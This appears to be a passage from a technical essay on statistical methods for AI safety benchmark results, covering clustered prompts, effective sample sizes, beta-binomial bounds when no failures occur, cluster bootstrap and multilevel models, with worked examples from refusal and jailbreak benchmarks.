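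For the earlier benchmark with 24 failures in 200 prompts from 20 templates, the effective sample size is 33.7 after the factor $C/(C-1)$, and 29.9 after the second step. The effective number of failures is 3.6, and the interval runs from about 3% to 29%, compared with 0.3% to 23.7% for the $t$ interval. The US National Center for Health Statistics, which uses this method, would not publish such a rate. It suppresses a percentage if the interval is more than 5 points wide and its width is more than 130% of the estimate (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017, *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*). Here the width is over 200% of the estimate.

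The method breaks down when there are no failures, because the first step divides zero by zero. Parker and colleagues tell analysts to use the actual sample size in that case. Inspect's clustered Wilson interval does the same, but the health statistics centre also flags the estimate for review by an official, who decides whether to publish it. (Large reports may suppress all flagged estimates automatically.)

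In a survey of doctor visits that Ward uses as an example, none of 376 visits by Hispanic men aged 18 to 44 involved congestive heart failure. The upper confidence limit for the rate is 0.98%, the same as for 376 independent visits. Among 440 visits by Hispanic women aged 65 and over, the rate was 3.9% and the effective sample size was only 119. If the men's visits had the same design effect, their upper limit would be 3.6%. The design effect may well differ between the two groups, but we can't tell from the men's data.

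So an evaluator who wants to use 274 when there are no failures has to get the correlation from another source. Kaur's objection to fractional sample sizes matters less here, since $1-0.05^{1/n}$ is defined for any positive $n$. The more serious problem is that the design effect describes the variance of a rate, while the bound depends on the probability of seeing no failures. Two sets of templates can have the same variance but different probabilities of producing no failures.

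*Confidence intervals for proportions estimated from complex sample designs* describes a 1999 gambling survey in New Zealand with rates of 1.3% and 0.5%. The survey's statisticians wanted to use Graubard and Korn's method, but were concerned that their survey, with its small clusters and very unequal weights, was unlike those in the original simulations. Many benchmarks also have small clusters, though most have equal weights.

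### The beta-binomial probability of no failures

Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model or an interval from generalized estimating equations. The second option is no help with a clean result, because it uses the sandwich variance. The beta-binomial model assumes that each template has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean $p$, and that responses are independent given that rate. Let $d=(1-\rho)/\rho$, the sum of the distribution's two parameters. The probability that a template of $m$ prompts has no failures is

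$$P_0=\prod_{j=0}^{m-1}\Big(1-\frac{d\,p}{d+j}\Big).$$

Each factor is the probability that the next prompt passes, given that the previous $j$ prompts from the template passed. The first is $1-p$. The later ones are closer to 1, because every pass makes it more likely that the template is easy. Ten related prompts are therefore more likely to all pass than ten unrelated ones.

With $C$ templates, the upper bound is the $p$ at which $P_0^C$ equals 5%. For 52 templates of ten prompts and no failures, the one-sided bounds are:

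| Correlation within templates | Effective sample size | Bound from effective sample size | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 | 0.57% | 0.57% |
| 0.1 | 274 | 1.1% | 0.82% |
| 0.3 | 141 | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 52 | 5.6% | 5.6% |

Both methods raise the bound, but the effective sample size raises it more. This isn't peculiar to the beta distribution. Let $X$ be the number of failures in a template. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the probability of at least one failure is at least $(\mathbb{E}X)^2/\mathbb{E}X^2$. With $D$ for the design effect, this gives

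$$\Pr(X>0)\ge\frac{mp}{(1-p)D+mp}.$$

When failures are rare, the right-hand side is close to $mp/D$, the value that the effective sample size implies, so the shortcut is close to the worst case for a given correlation. With a correlation of 0.1, the worst-case bound is 1.11%, and the shortcut gives 1.09%. The worst case would occur if every template with any failures had about two.

If responses are independent given the template's rate, a correlation of 0.1 gives a bound between 0.63% and 0.89%, depending on how the rates are distributed. The beta-binomial's 0.82% is one reasonable choice in that range. So for a result with no failures, Kaur is right that the substitution is only a heuristic, but it is conservative. The choice of correlation affects the bound more than the choice between the two methods.

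Clustering also weakens the evidence that a model has improved. Kaur measures the strength of this evidence by how much more likely a clean result is at one failure rate than at another. With 520 independent prompts, a clean result is 13.7 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%. With 52 templates of ten prompts and a within-template correlation of 0.1, the ratio falls to 6.2 under the beta-binomial model. By Kaur's calculation, a ratio of ten requires 458 independent prompts. With templates of ten and the same correlation, it would require 660.

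### Finding the correlation when nothing fails

A test with no failures provides no information about the correlation within clusters. If the true failure rate is zero, the probability of seeing no failures is 1 whatever the correlation, so every value of the correlation fits the data equally well. The evaluator can realistically get a value from earlier results on the same items, published values for similar items, or a test that makes the model fail more often.

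Earlier results are the best of these sources if an older model failed often enough. Without item-level data, a published design effect and the cluster size are enough to calculate the correlation, as *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* shows. A design effect of 2 in a survey with clusters of 30 implies a correlation of 0.034.

Values from other studies are riskier. *Prevalence of post-traumatic symptomatology and anxiety*, a survey of workers in Italian nursing homes, assumed a correlation of 0.05 because no similar study had reported one. The measured value was 0.08. With clusters of 50, this small difference would raise the design effect from 3.5 to 4.9.

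Even a correlation measured on the same benchmark can be wrong for a newer model. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the old model failed on 20% of the prompts from a tenth of the templates and never on the others, which gives a correlation of 0.18, and that the new model fails half as often overall. If training halved the failure rate within each bad template, the new correlation is 0.09. If training fixed half of the bad templates and left the rest unchanged, it is 0.19. Estimating the correlation from failures provoked by a stronger attack has the same weakness, because the attack may work on templates that are safe without it.

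If no value for the correlation is defensible, the evaluator can count templates instead of prompts. None of the 52 templates had a failure, so with 95% confidence at most 5.6% of such templates would produce any failures in ten prompts. The failure rate is also at most 5.6%, because it can't exceed the share of templates with a failure. This bound holds for any correlation, but it discards nearly all the benefit of having ten prompts per template. A Bayesian analysis can replace the missing information with a prior distribution, which then largely determines the answer.

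All of these bounds apply to flagged responses, so a bound on the true rate also requires the judge's sensitivity.

### Fifteen prompts or 75 responses

The same problem arises when a model refuses everything. *RefusalBench* includes a control set of 15 clearly harmful biology requests, which a well-aligned model is expected to refuse at least 95% of the time. Each model received every prompt five times. Seven of the 19 models, including all four from Anthropic, refused all 75 times. The benchmark reports a 95% Wilson interval of 95.1% to 100% for each of them.

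The lower limit depends on what counts as one observation:

| Counted as independent | Number | Wilson lower limit | Exact lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 75 | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Prompts | 15 | 79.6% | 78.2% |
| Templates | 8 | 67.6% | 63.1% |

Counting responses is right if the claim is only about these 15 prompts. Any differences in failure rate between the prompts only make the exact bound more conservative, because for a given average rate, zero failures are most likely when all the prompts have the same rate. An evaluator could also count responses for a wider population of prompts if repeated responses to the same prompt were uncorrelated.

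The pooled correlation of 0.022 from the main prompts would reduce the effective sample size from 75 to 69 and lower the Wilson limit only to 94.7%. The correlation of about 0.98 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 would reduce the effective sample size to 15. The benchmark reports that all of the Anthropic models' refusals on the control set came from content filtering at the infrastructure level. If the filter reads only the prompt, it will probably make the same decision all five times, so the repeats add little information beyond the first response.

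For a claim about similar harmful requests, 15 is therefore much closer to the right count than 75, at least for Anthropic's models. Even 15 may be too many, because the prompts come from only eight templates, each for a different type of task, and all eight belong to one family. If the claim extends to other ways of wording such requests, it is safer to count templates. Differences between templates matter less if the claim covers only requests built from these eight.

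A narrower population gives a tighter bound. The developers chose the 15 prompts from 43 eligible database records by rotating through the types of task. If that selection was as good as a random draw, and a model responds to each prompt the same way every time, the result rules out more than seven non-refusals among the 43. The model would then refuse at least 84% of the prompts that could have been chosen.

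The count matters because the control has a threshold of 95%. A perfect score puts the whole interval just above the threshold if the count is 75 responses, but can't show that a model meets it if the count is 15 prompts. For the Wilson limit to reach 95%, the benchmark would need 73 unrelated prompts with one response to each. That is two fewer responses than it uses now, though writing the extra prompts takes more work than repeating the old ones.

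### Two rates in the Claude 2 model card

The Claude 2 model card, which reports 4 flagged prompts out of 328 with five responses to each, has the same ambiguity. If the card counted every prompt with at least one harmful response, its rate of 1.2% is the chance that a user who tries a prompt five times gets at least one harmful answer. The rate per response is the chance of a harmful answer on a single try.

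The relation between the failure rate per prompt and the failure rate per response depends on the correlation between responses to the same prompt. In the beta-binomial model, the rate per prompt is $1-P_0$, where $P_0$ is the probability that none of the $m=5$ responses to a prompt fails. A rate of 1.2% per prompt corresponds to 0.29% per response if the correlation is 0.1, 0.54% if it is 0.5, and 1.0% if it is 0.9.

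A binomial interval over all 1,640 responses would not be justified even if the card gave the number of harmful ones. If all five responses to each of the four prompts were harmful, the exact interval for 20 out of 1,640 would run from 0.75% to 1.88%. But the evidence is four prompts with harmful responses out of 328, for which the exact interval was much wider, at 0.33% to 3.09%.

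## Bootstrap and multilevel models as alternatives

The clustered sandwich assumes little beyond independent clusters, but it needs many of them and some variation in the outcomes. The cluster bootstrap makes the same assumptions and replaces the formula with simulation. Multilevel models also assume how rates vary between clusters. In return they estimate each cluster's rate and can give an interval even when nothing fails. For the earlier data with 24 failures in 200 prompts from 20 templates, the three approaches give:

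| Method | Assumptions about templates | Output | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered sandwich with $t$ | Independent draws, and many of them | A standard error | 0.3–23.7% |
| Cluster bootstrap | The same | A simulated distribution for any statistic | 2.5–24% |
| Bayesian beta-binomial model | Independent draws with beta-distributed failure rates, plus priors | Distributions for the overall rate and for each template's rate | about 6–27% |

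The Bayesian row uses a uniform prior for the overall rate and a prior for the within-template correlation that averages about 0.6. Only this interval excludes a rate of 5%. If the rate were that low, a beta distribution that allowed for two templates with 8 failures each would make it unlikely for as many as seven templates to have any failures. The sandwich can't use the number of templates with failures because it depends only on the squared cluster totals. However, the Bayesian interval's use of that number is only reliable if the beta distribution describes well how failure rates vary across templates.

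### Resampling whole clusters

To run a cluster bootstrap, the evaluator:

1. draws $C$ clusters with replacement from the $C$ in the benchmark, so that some appear twice and others not at all;
2. keeps every response in the drawn clusters and recomputes the rate;
3. repeats both steps several thousand times.

The standard deviation of the recomputed rates is the standard error, and the middle 95% of them form the percentile interval.

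If the clusters are the same size, each recomputed rate is the average of $C$ independent draws from the observed cluster rates. Its variance is $\sum_c(p_c-\hat p)^2/C^2$, which is exactly the clustered sandwich variance. If the sizes differ, the number of items varies between resamples, so the rate is a ratio of two random totals. A first-order Taylor expansion of that ratio again gives the sandwich variance, and the approximation improves as the number of clusters grows.

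With few clusters of very different sizes, the bootstrap and the sandwich can give very different standard errors. For the benchmark with templates of 80, 10 and 10 prompts, 8 of the 27 equally likely resamples leave out the largest template. The bootstrap standard error is 19.8 points, about twice the 9.8 points from the uncorrected sandwich.

Evaluators should resample only the clusters. The observed template rates already include chance variation among the prompts, so resampling prompts within each drawn template counts that variation twice. With the 20 templates, this mistake raises the standard error from 5.5 to 5.7 points.

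The bootstrap is easier to use than the sandwich when the derivatives the sandwich needs are tedious or don't exist. For the ratio of two attack success rates, a median harm score or a judge-corrected rate, the evaluator only needs code that computes the estimate. For a judge-corrected rate, the evaluator has to keep each template's test responses and calibration cases together when resampling templates, so that the resamples preserve the covariance between them.

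Qiu calls the cluster bootstrap the resampling analogue of clustered standard errors, and it is no better than they are with few clusters. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items because they were too narrow in nearly all the simulations. That study did not cover clustered items, for which the comparable threshold is probably closer to 100 clusters than to 100 items.

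### Random effects for templates and items

A generalized linear mixed model describes the probability that item $i$ of template $c$ shows the outcome as

$$\log\frac{\pi_{ic}}{1-\pi_{ic}}=\beta+a_c+b_{ic},\qquad a_c\sim N(0,\sigma_a^2),\quad b_{ic}\sim N(0,\sigma_i^2).$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds, or logit. The random effects $a_c$ and $b_{ic}$ allow some templates and items to be more prone to failure than others. The model estimates their variances instead of a separate coefficient for every template. It can estimate $\sigma_i^2$ only if items have several responses.

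The model estimates a template's rate by moving the observed rate towards the overall rate, and it moves it further when the template has few prompts. Statisticians call this partial pooling. In the beta-binomial model, which has one rate per template, the estimate is $(m_cp_c+d\,p)/(m_c+d)$, with $d=(1-\rho)/\rho$ as before. For the 20 templates, with $\rho=0.53$, a template with 8 failures in ten prompts moves from 80% to 74%, and one with no failures moves from 0% to 1%. A developer could use these estimates, which the sandwich doesn't provide, to decide which jailbreaks to fix first.

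Partial pooling is especially useful when the data have gaps. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a Bayesian mixed model to 29,923 results from 54 models, 13 scaffolds (the software that lets a model act as an agent) and 1,117 tasks in nine benchmarks. The mixed model estimates combinations with few results partly from the other results. It also separates general differences between models from how well a particular model and scaffold work together.

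As with the clustered sandwich, a large variance between groups doesn't prove that the groups add sampling error. Qiu treated the 35 combinations of subject and difficulty in the MATH-500 benchmark as clusters and estimated a within-cluster correlation of 0.40. When each simulated test drew 12 of the 35 combinations, widening the interval to allow for this correlation raised its coverage from 58% to 95%. But when every test had the same mix of combinations, the ordinary interval covered the true score 99% of the time.

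### The average item and the population rate

The intercept $\beta$ is the log-odds of failure for an item whose random effects are zero. This item is average on the logit scale, but its rate is not the average rate. Suppose $\beta=-3$ and the combined random effects have a standard deviation of $\sigma=2$. The average item then fails $1/(1+e^{3})=4.7\%$ of the time. An item two standard deviations harder fails 73% of the time and one two standard deviations easier fails 0.1% of the time, so the hard items raise the mean far more than the easy ones lower it. The population rate is

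$$p=\int\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta+\sigma z)}}\,\varphi(z)\,dz=13.0\%,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. A developer who converted the intercept to a percentage and published 4.7% would understate the failure rate by almost two thirds.

The integral has no exact formula. The simplest way to compute it is to draw 100,000 values of $z$ from a standard normal distribution, convert each to a probability and take the average. Numerical integration avoids the simulation noise. A common shortcut is to divide $\beta$ by $\sqrt{1+0.346\,\sigma^2}$ before converting it to a probability, which gives 12.5% here. To get an interval, the evaluator repeats the calculation over many plausible pairs of $\beta$ and $\sigma$, such as draws from a Bayesian fit. Converting the interval for $\beta$ alone gives an interval for the rate on the average item.

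In this example, the hardest 16% of items account for about 60% of the failures. The multilevel model's estimate of the population rate therefore depends heavily on the upper tail of the assumed normal distribution, where a benchmark has few items. The plain average estimates the population rate without this assumption, and the clustered sandwich gives its standard error.

Odds ratios from mixed models can also differ from population odds ratios. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which includes the safety benchmarks BBQ and SafetyBench, reports odds ratios from models with a random intercept for each prompt, so each ratio compares two conditions on the same prompt. With $\beta=-3$ and $\sigma=2$, tripling the odds of failure on every prompt raises the population rate from 13.0% to 23.6%, which multiplies the population odds by only 2.1. A logistic regression with clustered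 standard errors would estimate this population odds ratio. BBQ also builds its questions from templates, so a prompt intercept alone would not account for the dependence between prompts from the same template.

### NIST's comparison of interval widths

Keller and colleagues tested mixed models for NIST's report AI 800-3, published in February 2026. They used simulated data and the results of 22 frontier models on three capability benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, which has difficult science questions, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. For accuracy on new questions of the same kind, they compared three methods:

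- a simple average, with the standard deviation of the results divided by $\sqrt n$ as its standard error;
- an average over several trials per question, without a regression;
- a generalized linear mixed model.

On GPQA-Diamond, the three methods gave similar accuracy estimates. The simple average had the widest intervals and the mixed model the narrowest. NIST describes the simple average's intervals as valid for this purpose, so the mixed model improves precision rather than correcting overconfidence. According to NIST, this gain depends on the model being well specified. For accuracy on the fixed set of questions, the simple average's intervals are too wide.

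The multilevel model also separates variation within questions from variation between them, which an average can't do. The tested models scored about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on word problems about tables and one on logical validity. On the table task, their results were more consistent within a single question but differed more between questions. In a safety benchmark, the same analysis could distinguish a model that sometimes fails on each prompt from one that always fails on a few.

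This decomposition has two levels, between questions and within a question, so a benchmark built from templates needs a third. It is also unclear whether the gain in precision would hold for rare failures, where the estimate depends more on the tail of the assumed distribution.

### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute supports multilevel models more strongly. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present a framework and software for Bayesian versions. The analyst specifies a prior distribution for each unknown, and the software combines the priors with the data into a posterior distribution. Luettgau and colleagues argue that partial pooling keeps estimates stable even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, where $t$-tests and the central limit theorem become unreliable.

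Luettgau and colleagues' first example has plenty of data, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet answering 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. Their Bayesian model estimates Claude's accuracy at 47% (95% interval 44–49%) on coding and 84% (83–85%) on reasoning. Multiplying the binomial standard errors by 1.96 gives almost the same intervals, 44–50% and 83–85%. Luettgau and colleagues describe the conventional standard errors as too narrow, but they compare a single standard error with a 95% interval.

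They also say that the plain average over all items overestimates overall performance. That average is about 78%, while their model's overall estimate is roughly 66%, halfway between the two domains. The estimates differ because the model weights domains equally, while the plain average weights items equally. An evaluator can choose either estimand without a Bayesian model.

The example they describe as low in data uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. Four models attempted each task about ten times per setting, for 11,650 results in all. On most tasks, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. A beta-binomial model predicted the data better than a binomial one. This is good evidence for modelling the dependence between repeated attempts, but it doesn't test the method with fewer than 20 data points in total, and none of the examples measures coverage.

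With so little data, the prior could determine the result. In the first example, the prior for the standard deviation between domains has a scale of only 0.1 logits, while the two domains differ by 1.8 logits. Thousands of responses override this prior, but with 20 responses per domain, the prior would remove more than 90% of the observed gap. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the priors before fitting a model, which should expose such a problem.

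Their rule for declaring two models equivalent is riskier. They accept equivalence if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's, which can happen because one model has very few results and therefore a wide interval. For a safety claim, it would be better to set the largest acceptable difference in advance and check whether the interval for the difference stays below it.

### Simulations with small benchmarks

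Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) make the strongest criticism of the usual error bars in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They accept intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) for benchmarks with thousands of items, but argue that these intervals are usually far too narrow for small benchmarks. In each simulated setting, they drew 100 true rates, generally from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), which gave 80,000 data sets per setting.

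With independent questions, nominal 95% CLT intervals had 92.5% coverage at 100 questions and lower coverage with fewer. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior both had close to 95% coverage. For $k$ successes in $n$ questions, the Bayesian interval is the middle 95% of a beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k+1$.

For clustered questions, they used the beta-binomial model with an overall rate of $\theta$. They drew $d$ from an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the correlation within clusters averages about 0.6. The clustered standard error did not give the correct coverage in small samples. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian interval based on the same clustered model did so at every sample size. To compute it, the evaluator:

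1. draws 10,000 pairs of $\theta$ and $d$ from their priors;
2. weights each pair by the beta-binomial probability of the observed cluster counts;
3. resamples the pairs in proportion to these weights and takes the middle 95% of the values of $\theta$.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated comparisons between two models, on separate or shared questions, and a score that is not a simple average. They recommend Bayesian intervals for all of these cases, and either Wilson or Bayesian intervals for one model on independent questions.

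### How far the result reaches

The Bayesian method's good coverage in the main simulations is mathematically guaranteed. If the true rates come from the same prior that the analysis uses, a 95% posterior interval contains the true value 95% of the time on average, whatever the sample size. These simulations confirm that the code works, but they can't show that the prior suits real benchmarks.

Bowyer and colleagues tested other assumptions in an appendix, drawing $\theta$ from distributions concentrated around 17%, 50% and 83%, and also fixing it at 50%, 80% and 95%. The clustered Bayesian interval's coverage stayed close to nominal. This is much better evidence, but the tests did not vary the distribution of $d$. That distribution gives a correlation below 0.1 a probability of about one in 8,000, although measured correlations on RACE-H and SWE-bench Verified are that low. With many clusters,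 the data would outweigh the prior, but with few, the interval would probably be too wide.

The uniform prior also affects the CLT result, because it makes every number of successes from 0 to $n$ equally likely. All 100 answers therefore agree in 2 of 101 data sets, and the CLT interval then has zero width and always misses the true rate. These cases account for about 2.0 of the 2.5 percentage points of missing coverage. With 100 independent items, coverage is 94.3% at a fixed failure rate of 50%, 87.7% at 5%, and only 63% at 1%. Averaging over a uniform prior therefore understates the problem for safety benchmarks, where failures are often rare.

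The clustered intervals in these simulations used the normal critical value and a standard error with no small-sample correction. CR2 and the wild cluster bootstrap already existed, although Bowyer and colleagues wrote that they knew of no readily available frequentist method for such data. They tried a $t$ interval only for comparing two models on separate questions. Its coverage was better, but with very few questions it was more than 100 percentage points wide. The study therefore shows little about corrected methods when there are 20 or 50 clusters and failures are common.

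No correction helps when all the labels agree, as the case of no failures showed. If responses within a cluster always agree and the true rate is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, ten clusters produce identical labels in 2 of 11 data sets on average, so any rescaled sandwich interval has at most 82% coverage. The criticism applies fully to the corrected sandwich here.

A Bayesian interval never has zero width, but when there are no failures it depends heavily on the prior. For 52 templates of ten prompts and no failures, the priors of Bowyer and colleagues give a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 3.4%. The beta-binomial bound in the earlier table was 0.82% for a correlation of 0.1 and 2.0% for 0.5. The Bayesian limit is higher because the prior favours strong correlations, and a result with no failures can't correct that.

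Arawjo's later simulations support part of the argument. They used synthetic data and subsets of real benchmark results with 15 to 100 items, and the Wilson interval maintained its coverage. But for comparing two models on the same items, Bonett and Price's adjusted frequentist interval had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues, and was much faster. The Bayesian method also got worse above about 125 items, probably because few of its 10,000 prior draws fit a larger data set well. The same problem could affect the clustered version. Taking more draws or using a standard sampler would fix it.

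For clustered data, a threshold of "a few hundred datapoints" should refer to the number of clusters instead. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), a test of whether AI agents act illegally under EU law, has 600 requests based on 60 originals, with ten trials per request. It reports intervals with standard errors clustered by original request. If the cluster means are roughly normal and the 60 clusters are of equal size, these intervals have coverage of about 94%. If the 600 requests were based on only six originals, coverage would be about 87%.

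### Choosing a method

The number of clusters and the number of failures usually matter most:

| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| At least 50 clusters of similar size, with failures in many of them | Clustered sandwich |
| The same, but with an estimate that is hard to differentiate | Cluster bootstrap |
| About 10 to 50 clusters, or very unequal ones | Corrected sandwich, with a beta-binomial model as a check |
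| Fewer than about 10 clusters | Multilevel model with a correlation taken from earlier results |
| Very few failures or none | Beta-binomial bound over a range of correlations |
| Rates needed for each template, or many untested combinations | Multilevel model |

The cut-offs are rough, because one dominant template can make 50 clusters behave like three. Lin adds that researchers can aggregate the data when they want to estimate a cluster-level summary. An evaluator who wants the equally weighted average of template rates can treat each template's rate as an ordinary data point.

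A multilevel model is worth its extra assumptions only if the evaluator can check them. One check is to simulate new data from the fitted model and compare the number of templates without failures and the worst template's failure rate with the real results. Another is to refit the model with the scale of the prior for the between-cluster variance doubled, then halved. If the upper limit for the failure rate changes from 2% to 5%, the evaluator should report both figures, because the data don't show which is right.
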